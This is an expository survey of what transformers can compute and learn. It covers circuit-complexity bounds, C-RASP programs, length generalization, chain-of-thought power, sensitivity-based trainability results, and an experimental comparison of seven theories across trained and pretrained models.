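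It is often hard to tell whether a task needs a chain of sequential steps. Counting, for example, can be done in parallel even though it looks sequential. One clerk counting a thousand ballots one by one needs a thousand steps, while thirty-two clerks with about thirty ballots each finish in a small fraction of the time, even after adding up their totals.

Theorists usually ask whether one transformer can solve a task at every input length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, explain that a maximum length would make every task finite, which erases most of the differences between tasks. A large enough network could then store all the answers. So a theorem that rules out a task shows that no single transformer of fixed size can solve it at all lengths, though a transformer may still solve it at length 20 or 2,000.

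### Circuits of fixed depth

Most of the known limits come from comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a task at every length requires a family of circuits, one per length.

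Three circuit classes matter here, and all of them limit circuit size to polynomial growth in the input length (such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, but not $2^n$). AC0 contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also has constant depth but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value. NC1 limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, so a million-bit input gets about twice the depth of a thousand-bit one. AC0 is contained in TC0, which is contained in NC1.

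Which circuits can simulate a transformer depends on how theorists simplify attention. Under hard attention, each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved that AC0 circuits can simulate any unmasked hard-attention transformer. Softmax attention averages over all positions, so a head can count, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate softmax transformers, and Chiang (2025) extended the result to circuit families that a simple rule generates.

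The TC0 result assumes that the numbers inside the network have about $\log n$ bits of precision. Strobl and colleagues explain that with a constant number of bits, attention cannot spread evenly over a long enough string because every weight rounds to zero. If the smallest positive number is 1/256, a weight of 1/1,000 rounds to zero. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* cites a proof that constant precision limits softmax transformers to AC0. Numbers of unlimited precision can hold unlimited information, so theorems that allow them can make a network look more powerful than any real one.

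These results show that such a transformer can solve only tasks in TC0, not that it can solve all of them. Nobody has determined whether transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every task in TC0. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) proved that transformers with fixed precision cannot.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) proved that transformers with hard attention and a causal mask recognize exactly the star-free languages. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize it by reading from left to right. The star-free languages are the regular languages that a formula can describe using single symbols, concatenation, "or" and "not", without the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. They can express the order of events, such as "every a has a b somewhere after it", but not counting in cycles, such as "the number of a's is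 even".

### Programs made of counts

Circuit classes are mostly used to show what a transformer can't do. Showing that it can do something requires supplying the weights, and C-RASP makes that easier. Yang and Chiang (2024) designed this small programming language so that each program translates directly into a causal transformer with softmax attention. A C-RASP program moves information between positions only by counting how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition. Its other operations compare counts, add them, and combine true-or-false values, all within a single position.

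Take the task of deciding whether round brackets balance. Let $x_j$ be the symbol at position $j$, and let $\#[\,j \le i : \ldots]$ stand for the number of positions up to $i$ that meet the condition. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
O(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j \text{ is an opening bracket}\,]\\
C(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : x_j \text{ is a closing bracket}\,]\\
\text{Bad}(i) &= \big(O(i) < C(i)\big)\\
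V(i) &= \#[\,j \le i : \text{Bad}(j)\,]\\
\text{Accept}(i) &= \big(V(i)=0\big) \wedge \big(O(i)=C(i)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

A string balances if no point in it has more closings than openings so far, and if the totals match at the end. On the string `(()))(` the program gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| $O$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
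| $C$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| $V$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The program correctly answers "yes" at position 4, because the first four symbols, `(())`, balance. At position 6 the counts of opening and closing parentheses are equal again, at three each, but $V$ still records the violation at position 5, so the program rejects the whole string.

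An attention head whose query and key matrices are zero averages evenly over all positions up to $i$, as in the NoPE construction, so it can compute a count divided by $i$. If the value is 1 at opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs $O(i)/i$. A second head in the same layer outputs $C(i)/i$, and the feed-forward network compares the two, which at position 5 are 2/5 and 3/5. A head in the next layer averages the Bad values, which gives 1/5 at position 5 and 1/6 at position 6, and any average above zero means rejection. Two layers are enough, the same weights work for every length, and the construction needs no positional encoding. Its weakness is that the evidence of one violation shrinks as $1/i$, as the position signal does in a NoPE model.

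With two types of bracket, a program that only counts each type separately would wrongly accept `([)]`. If nesting depth has a fixed limit, a program can count the openings and closings of each type at each depth. In `([)]` a round bracket closes at depth two, where only a square one has opened, so the counts at that depth don't match. With unlimited nesting, no C-RASP program can handle two types, although TC0 circuits can.

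Symbol counts also don't determine which of several events came last. Suppose b turns a light on, a turns it off and e does nothing. Whether the light is on depends on the most recent symbol other than e, which can't be determined from the number of a's and b's so far. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that C-RASP cannot express this task, even with some added information about position. A hard-attention head can do it by attending to the latest a or b. However, C-RASP can decide whether brackets balance at unlimited depth and hard attention can't, so neither model can express everything the other can.

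### Majority, parity and five cups

Majority is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. A one-line C-RASP program solves it by comparing two counts, and a single threshold gate can also compute it. Proofs from the 1980s show that AC0 circuits cannot, so hard-attention transformers provably can't either.

AC0 circuits can't compute parity, but TC0 circuits can. Let $T_k$ be a threshold gate that outputs 1 if the string contains at least $k$ ones. Then

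$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \cdots$$

equals 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 10110 has three ones, so $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ output 1 and the sum is $1-1+1=1$. One further threshold gate reads off the answer, so the depth is constant, but the number of gates grows with the string, while a transformer's weights do not. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022) nevertheless built, by hand, a softmax transformer that recognizes it perfectly at every length, so parity is within a transformer's reach in principle. Whether training finds such weights is a separate question, and small transformers usually fail.

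Suppose five cups stand in a row, each input token specifies a way to rearrange them, and the task is to give the final arrangement. There are 120 possible rearrangements, which form the set $S_5$, so a machine that reads from left to right needs only 120 states. A parallel method replaces each neighbouring pair of rearrangements with the single one that has the same effect, and repeats this until one remains. A list of 1,024 rearrangements takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the task is in NC1.

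Barrington (1989) proved that tracking five cups through a list of rearrangements is also as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof uses such a list to imitate a logical AND. Let $a$ move the cups around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and $b$ around 1→3→5→4→2→1. The list applies $a$, then $b$, then the reverse of $a$, then the reverse of $b$. If the first input is false, $a$ and its reverse are replaced by "do nothing", so $b$ and its reverse cancel and the cups end where they started. The same happens if the second input, which controls $b$, is false. If both inputs are true, the cups end up moved around the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. Because this is again a cycle through all five cups, it can serve as an input to the next AND. Each level of a circuit multiplies the length of the list by four, so a circuit ten levels deep becomes a list of about a million rearrangements. With four or fewer cups, a few levels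 of this construction always return the cups to where they started, whatever the inputs, and threshold circuits of constant depth can do the task.

A constant-depth threshold circuit for five cups would therefore solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer covered by the TC0 result can track five cups at every input length in a single pass.

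*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has proved that any explicit problem lies beyond TC0 circuits deeper than a small constant. AI systems have since solved many open problems in the theory of computation, among them whether VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof, released in November, gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

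| Task | Masked hard attention (star-free) | AC0 circuits | TC0 circuits | C-RASP programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | no | no | yes | yes |
| Parity | no | no | yes | no |
| Balanced brackets, one type, any depth | no | no | yes | yes |
| Latest symbol other than e | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rearranging five cups | no | no | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | no |

Only one entry in the table depends on the conjecture. The other three entries for the cups follow from parity, because a list that contains only "swap the first two cups" and "do nothing" is a parity problem.

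Even if the conjecture is true, the limit is far off for a deep network. With the pairing method, each additional layer can double the number of rearrangements a transformer combines, so in principle ten layers could handle about a thousand and twenty layers about a million. A proof about all lengths therefore wouldn't explain why such a network fails on a list of thirty.

### What choosing by content adds

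Yang and Chiang, and later Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), proved that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers recognize the same languages. This holds even though C-RASP programs compile into heads that average uniformly, without matching queries with keys, the main feature of attention. The transformers in these proofs compute each average exactly and round only afterwards, so the AC0 upper bound for constant-precision transformers doesn't apply to them.

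The construction that proves the equivalence can be very large. To imitate a head that matches queries with keys, it keeps separate counts for every query the head could form. If a query vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, there are $2^{pd}$ possible queries, or about 4.3 billion for four eight-bit numbers.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves that a blowup of this kind is unavoidable. The input is a database of $L = 2^m$ items followed by a query. Each item has a key, a list of $m$ entries that are each +1 or −1, and a value of +1 or −1. Every possible key occurs once, and the task is to output the value that belongs to the queried key. Any C-RASP program for the task needs at least

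$$\frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}$$

different counts.

The proof compares the number of possible databases with the number of possible combinations of counts. The program finishes its counts over the database before the query arrives, so they must determine the answer to every possible query. There are $2^L$ ways to assign the values, and if two of them produced identical counts, the program would answer some query wrongly for one of them. But $s$ counts, each between 0 and $L$, have at most $(L+1)^s$ combinations. So $(L+1)^s \ge 2^L$, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

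One softmax head of width $m+2$ solves the same task. It scores each item by the dot product of the query and the item's key, multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(3m)$. Each entry in which a key differs from the query cuts the item's weight by a factor of $3m$. Together, the $m$ keys that differ in one entry get a third as much weight as the matching item, and keys that differ in more entries add little. The matching item gets at least 41% of the attention, and all the wrong items together get at most 17%. The query position also attends to itself, but its value is zero. The output therefore has the right sign even if every wrong item has the opposite value.

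For keys of 20 entries, the softmax head needs a width of 22, whereas a C-RASP program needs more than 52,000 counts. The paper also proves that if all of a transformer's heads average uniformly, a network with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers must have a width of at least $2^m/(D(p+m))$ for keys of $m$ entries. A 32-layer network with 16-bit numbers would need a width of about 910 for 20-entry keys and about 729,000 for 30-entry keys. The bound grows exponentially with key length, but so does the database, so the bound is roughly proportional to the number of stored items. Without matching by content, the network has to carry nearly the whole database forward in its vectors. In training on databases of up to 64 items, softmax models solved the task every time, while uniform-attention models fell almost to chance.

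Basic C-RASP also cannot express induction heads. An induction head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which again requires knowing which occurrence came last.

### Which rules carry over to longer inputs

A C-RASP program is the same at every length, so a transformer that has learned one from short strings already has the right rule for long ones. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a similar, testable idea called the RASP-L conjecture. It holds that transformers are likely to generalize to longer inputs exactly on the tasks that a simple program can solve in RASP-L, a programming language for transformers that restricts the use of position. Experiments supported the conjecture, but RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that no RASP-L program could solve a given task.

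Huang and colleagues proved a version of the idea by replacing training with an idealized procedure. For each context length $n$, the procedure picks, from the transformers that reproduce the target function on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, one with the lowest or nearly the lowest complexity score. The score sums the numbers of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on position and reaches far back.

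The theorem links success under this procedure to a theoretical model called a Limit Transformer, which has unlimited context and fixed precision. Its position vectors must repeat with a fixed period, and any bonus that a head gives for position must depend only on distance and vanish beyond some fixed distance. If a Limit Transformer of this kind computes the target function, then for every $n$ beyond some length $N_0$, every transformer the procedure picks is correct on all inputs of length up to $n$, twice the length it had to fit. The converse also holds if the complexity scores stay bounded as $n$ grows.

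The proof works by elimination. A bounded score leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and once the procedure has to fit inputs of that length, it can no longer pick that algorithm, so eventually only correct ones remain.

The guarantee covers any C-RASP program, including one that uses periodic or local information about position. It therefore covers majority, balanced brackets of one type, and strings of the form aaabbbccc with equal numbers of each letter, even for models without positional encodings (NoPE). It also covers checking whether a string of a's has even length, which requires periodic position information, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats, because an induction head with local position information can find the symbol that follows each one.

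Copying arbitrary strings is not covered, because no Limit Transformer of the permitted kind can check at every length whether the second half of an input repeats the first. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input of $2N$ symbols and Bob has the second. Huang and colleagues proved that Alice can send Bob a message of only $O(\log N)$ bits that lets him work out everything the Limit Transformer computes on his half. But Bob needs all $N$ of her symbols to check whether his half repeats hers. The same argument excludes the addition of $n$-digit numbers. Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about copying for single heads that use only relative position.

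The theorem covers learned position tables and NoPE but not RoPE. It assumes that the network fits every short input perfectly and has a nearly optimal complexity score, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. It gives no value for $N_0$, so it can't predict whether training on 50 tokens is enough. A network may also generalize over a modest range on a task outside the class, since the theorem implies only that some measure of the network's complexity must keep growing with length. Even so, the predictions agreed with experiments on strings up to three times the training length.

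### What writing out steps adds

The limits above apply to a single pass, and a model can exceed them by using a chain of thought. In the five-cups task, it can write down the arrangement after each instruction. To find the next arrangement, it attends to the last one it wrote and to the next instruction, then looks up the result in a table. The table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries whatever the length of the list, so a feed-forward network of fixed size can hold it. For a list of a thousand instructions, the model writes a thousand tokens.

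Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that a transformer with unlimited steps can carry out any computation by simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer averages the recorded moves to compute the machine's current position on the tape. It then attends to the token from the machine's last visit to that position to find which symbol is there.

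This proof relies on idealizations. Its encoder-decoder construction uses a form of hard attention in which tied positions share the weight equally, and it encodes each position $i$ with values such as $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$. Distinguishing these values takes more bits as the text grows, so a real model with fixed precision and a limited context can simulate the machine only up to some length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) worked out how much power written steps add to a transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little over a single pass. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can recognize every regular language, including the one for the five cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

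With unlimited written steps, a transformer can solve more problems than it can in a single pass. Every task in TC0, as the transformer results define it, can be solved in polynomial time, and some solvable problems provably take longer. For the five cups, the advantage of writing steps down depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is the only known reason a single pass should fail.

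Chain-of-thought steps take a lot of computation because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Writing $t$ tokens takes about $t^2/2$ lookups per head, not counting those into the prompt. If the model writes one token per step, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of $n$ symbols needs a million tokens for a thousand symbols. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of steps for particular problems, including Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) for hard attention, so in some cases no shorter chain of thought would work.

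More layers can reduce the number of steps. In the cups task, three rounds of pairing can combine the last written arrangement with the next seven instructions, so the model writes one token for every seven instructions, or 143 tokens for a list of a thousand.

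## Which of the functions it can compute does training find?

Chiang and Cholak showed that some transformer weights compute parity at every length, but training usually doesn't find them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. When several functions fit the examples, which one training finds depends on how many weight settings compute each function and on whether these small steps lead to them. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't establish either of these.

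### How often a single bit matters

Much of the theory of what transformers learn rests on sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length $n$,

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. With three bits there are only eight strings to check.

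| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Parity | Majority | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the eight strings | | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority and flipping the 0 doesn't, so majority has sensitivity 2 there. The average sensitivities of the three functions differ more as strings get longer. At 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority (it grows like $\sqrt{n}$), and almost zero for AND.

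### Why parity solutions are fragile

Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 bits. Flipping one bit then moves the head's average by 0.001, and for parity that flip has to reverse the answer. Some later step must magnify the difference, and layer normalization can do it. Transformers apply this operation in every layer to keep the size of their vectors under control. It rescales a vector $y$ to

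$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(y) + \varepsilon}},$$

where the mean and variance run over the vector's own entries and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, the denominator is nearly zero and small differences become large. Chiang and Cholak's construction depends on this.

Suppose that flipping an input bit swaps the first and last entries of the vector (5.001, 5, 5, 4.999). With $\varepsilon = 0$, normalization gives (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), which increases the gap between those entries from 0.002 to 2.83. If a small change to one weight raises the second entry to 5.01, the denominator grows sixfold and the normalized gap falls to 0.46. With 10,000 bits, the gap before normalization is ten times smaller. The normalized gap is still 2.83 with the original weights, but only 0.05 after the change.

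Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that any transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile in this way. They first show that a sensitive function needs large weights or strong magnification. Let $B(x)$ be the largest magnification in each layer, multiplied over the layers, let $C$ be a constant set by the sizes of the weights and embeddings, and let $H$ be the number of heads. Then

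$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

For parity the right-hand side keeps growing with length. For majority it doesn't, so fixed weights and modest magnification can be enough.

Their main theorem concerns sharpness, the average squared change in the output $T_\theta(x)$ when the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

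$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

For a network with $K$ layers, vectors of width $d > 12K$ and answers of +1 or −1,

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n} - K e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

The last term is negligible in a wide network, so for parity the bound is close to 1, the error of a network that answers 0 to every string. However small the change to the weights, the network becomes useless once the input is long enough. The error is therefore low only in a very narrow region around a solution to parity, and the region narrows as the strings get longer. This also explains poor length generalization on parity, since weights slightly off the exact solution can be right on every training string and wrong on long ones.

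Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and kept the runs that fitted their target function. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, for majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. So training does sometimes find a sharp minimum that computes parity when strings are short.

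Parity is difficult when the network must compute it in a single pass. If the network can write down the parity so far after each bit, each new answer depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next input. Sensitivity per step therefore stays constant as the input grows, and the measured sharpness remained low even at lengths around 300.

The theorem covers only networks without a causal mask and infinitely long inputs, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path that training takes through it. Transformers can also compute parity without layer normalization. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that does so with softmax attention, with or without a causal mask, and proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity. The construction's position vectors may grow polynomially with input length, which Hahn and Rofin's bound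 on $C$ excludes. The result extends what transformers are known to represent, but is not evidence that training would find the construction.

### What random weights tend to compute

The functions that untrained networks compute are a clue to what trained ones will learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues explain why. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$. If training worked by drawing random networks until one fitted the examples, it would find each fitting function with probability proportional to $P(f)$. Training doesn't draw at random, but they cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2021) in which ordinary training found functions in roughly these proportions across a range of networks and data sets.

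The low sensitivity of untrained transformers depends somewhat on how the weights are drawn. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were heavily skewed toward insensitive functions and LSTMs were not. With the starting weights used in practice, both were insensitive, and the transformers only somewhat more so. The gap persisted when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both became more sensitive during training, but by the time they fitted every label, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

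Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to the loss landscape. They trained transformers on part of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and used the trained networks to label the rest. The completed function was less sensitive than the random one. New networks trained to fit it also reached flatter minima than networks trained to fit the random function.

Average sensitivity leaves out some of the picture. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at how sensitivity varies from string to string. Majority has exponentially many strings on which no single flip matters, such as a string of all ones. Parity has none. Neither does the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. They prove that a transformer with random weights and $\varepsilon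 = 0$ almost surely has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings at every sufficiently large length $N$, where $D$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers. Random weights therefore almost surely fail to compute parity, or even the first bit, once inputs are long enough.

Kövér and colleagues checked whether the result reflects a bias of the transformer or whether most functions have such strings anyway. A function chosen uniformly at random has at least one such string with a probability of only about 0.63.

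The paper calls these functions "unlearnable", which is too strong for practice. For a four-layer network of width 256, the formula gives a number larger than the number of strings that exist until $N$ passes about 200, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths. Transformers also learned majority, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its solutions fill a region of non-negligible volume in weight space.

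Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. On two sets of labelled reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that trained transformers were less sensitive than trained LSTMs. The two also performed similarly on artificial tasks with strings of varying length.

### A few inputs among many

Many useful functions depend on only a few of their inputs. The sentiment of a review, for example, may depend on three words out of four hundred. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows why attention suits such functions. One head can put nearly all its weight on the $s$ positions that matter. If the inputs are bits, the feed-forward network can then look up the answer among the $2^s$ possible patterns at those positions.

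The head's weights need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length to find those positions. Suppose three positions receive a score of $g$ and all others receive zero. For those three to get 99% of the attention, $g$ must be about 10.4 in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 17.3 in a text of a million.

Edelman and colleagues use this to show that, for networks with bounded weights, the number of examples sufficient for reliable generalization grows only logarithmically with context length. They tested the prediction by training a transformer on strings of $T$ random bits, each labeled with the AND of the same three positions. With $T = 400$ there are about 10.6 million possible triples. Each label reveals at most one bit of information, so no learner can identify the triple from fewer than 24 examples. Doubling $T$ raises that minimum by only three. The transformer overfitted with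 100 examples and found the rule with 200, and the number it needed grew more slowly than $T$. However, the bound may grow in proportion to context length if training also sets a large table of position vectors.

Training can take many steps even with enough examples. Known hardness results imply that the number of steps a gradient method needs to learn a parity of $s$ bits hidden among $T$ input bits grows roughly as $T^s$. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers learned three-bit parities hidden among up to 20 bits, with accuracy staying at chance for a long time and then jumping suddenly. They left open why training succeeded.

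Later experiments confirmed the preference and found its limits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to compute the parity of four bits hidden among 40. Transformers learned the task from as few as 2,500 examples, while LSTMs memorized their training strings and did no better than chance on new ones. LSTMs did better than transformers on the parity of all 40 bits. Transformers also failed to generalize well with five relevant bits among 100, and overfitted in every run on the four-bit task when they had only 1,000 examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity doesn't by itself explain the success on hidden parities. *Trapped by simplicity* found that LSTMs generally failed when the inputs were noisy, and that whether transformers succeeded depended on the function.

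### Copying what came next

Training readily finds induction heads, the circuits that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a story contains "Miro slept" and later mentions "Miro" again. In the standard circuit, a head in one layer has already recorded, at the position of "slept", that the previous token was "Miro". A head in a later layer matches the current "Miro" to that record, attends to "slept" and raises its probability as the next token. Each step is a single lookup, the first by a distance of one and the second by content, and attention does both kinds well.

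Elhage et al. (2021) and Olsson et al. (2022) found such circuits in pretrained language models of many sizes. For training to produce them, copying must help predict the training text. It helps when tokens recur within a text and what follows them changes from one text to the next, as with the names in a story or the variables in a program. If "Miro" came before "slept" in every document, a network could store that pair in its weights and wouldn't need the earlier sentence.

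The task in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* isolates that condition. Each string is a fresh random sequence over four symbols in which neighbours always differ. The network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Because the strings are random, the network cannot solve the task by storing a fixed table of pairs. Small transformers trained from scratch learned the task at every length tested, up to 256 symbols.

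The same study also included a two-hop version of the task, in which the network takes the symbol it has just found, looks back for that symbol's previous occurrence, and moves one place forward. Transformers solved this only for strings of eight symbols, and never solved three hops. Weights that perform a fixed number of hops exist, so these failures arise in training, which finds a single lookup much more easily than a chain of them.

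### Seven theories and one set of experiments

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran these tests to find out which theory of transformers best predicts what training finds. Four of their seven candidates are the star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. A fifth, sensitivity, counts a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to length. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats positions as machines that exchange messages over a fixed number of rounds and can compute anything between rounds. Bounded attention prefix oracles (BAPO) allow only a short summary and a few selected tokens to pass from any earlier part of the input to the rest. The researchers worked out whether each theory makes each of 19 tasks easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had none.

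They then ran three experiments, counting a task as solved at a given length if accuracy reached 90%, with accuracy on most tasks rescaled so that guessing scores zero. In the first, they trained and tested a four-layer transformer with RoPE on the same length, using lengths from 8 to 256. Training sets ranged from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds and 2,048 training steps for every run. In the second, they trained networks on lengths 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using 27 configurations that combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, so that the models had to answer at once.

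| Task | Same length as in training | Longer than in training | Pretrained, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | solved | solved | failed |
| Parity | failed | failed | failed |
| Induction, one hop | solved | solved | failed |
| Induction, two or three hops | failed | failed | failed |
| Brackets, one type, limited depth | solved | failed | failed |
| Brackets, one type, any depth | failed | solved | failed |
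| Brackets, two types, limited depth | solved | failed | failed |
| Brackets, two types, any depth | failed | failed | failed |
| Binary addition | failed | failed | failed |

"Failed" here means that no run met the standard at the longest length, though networks did well on some of these tasks when inputs were short. For instance, they handled brackets of any depth up to 64 pairs. Binary addition worked only for small numbers, but accuracy varied widely between seeds and improved with more data, which suggests a difficulty in learning rather than a hard limit.

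The networks did worse on parity than any limit on expressivity would require. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the 65,536 training examples repeat each one hundreds of times. Even so, the five networks labelled between 49.7% and 59.1% of their training strings correctly, which is a failure of optimization. Altabaa and colleagues think parity's sensitivity is the closest explanation, although Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes long inputs and eight bits is short. The limit of 2,048 training steps probably contributed, since Hahn and Rofin's successful runs fit parity at lengths well above eight.

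Another task shows how much the training signal matters. The network had to decide whether a given connection was in a list of a graph's connections. It failed when the researchers labelled only the final answer. When they put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not, small transformers learned the task at every length but one.

| Theory | Matches, same length (of 19) | Matches, longer inputs (of 16) | Matches, pretrained models (of 17) |
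|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of the 9 it covers | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row, counted from the same results, gives the score for predicting that every task is hard. Most tasks in the set turned out hard, so this prediction beats TC0 in every column and beats all seven theories on the pretrained models. TC0 rates 17 of the 19 tasks as easy because threshold circuits can solve them, but transformers learned only eight of those 17 at the full length.

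For networks trained from scratch, C-RASP predicted the results better than assuming failure every time. At equal lengths, it was wrong in three cases. It rates one-hop induction and looking up a symbol by its position as hard, because its programs can't select by content, but transformers learned both. It rates brackets of one type at any depth as easy, but the RoPE networks failed beyond 64 pairs. C-RASP is also sometimes right for the wrong reason. It correctly rates parity as hard because its programs can't express it, but the transformers in the experiment could surely have represented the parity of eight bits.

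A transformer did learn the same bracket task in the experiment on longer inputs, where the researchers could choose among positional encodings. Only one of the 27 configurations worked at all lengths up to 256 pairs, and only with one of five seeds. It was a medium-sized network with no positional encoding and a special token at the start of the text, which is also what the counting program for brackets needs. This suggests that training can find the solution that theory supplies, though it rarely did in this experiment.

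No position encoding generalized best on every task. Sinusoidal position vectors generalized well to longer inputs on symbol lookup when the range of positions was fixed, and relative encodings did so on one-hop induction. Only NoPE, which uses no explicit position encoding, generalized well on brackets of any depth. One-hop induction carried over to length 256 in five of the 27 configurations. Networks forced to attend uniformly, as C-RASP programs do, did substantially worse on many tasks. Networks easily learned hidden ANDs and ORs of a few bits but learned hidden parities unreliably, with at most one run in 25 succeeding at each input length from 64 bits up.

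### Pretrained models, with and without written steps

The five pretrained models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. Without reasoning, the models were reliable only at checking whether every bit in a string is one and whether a connection appears in a list. They failed at the majority task on long strings, which a small network trained only on that task handles easily, so the transformer architecture itself can't be the cause. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenization, training data and competition between many tasks in one set of weights as possible causes, but they did not test them separately.

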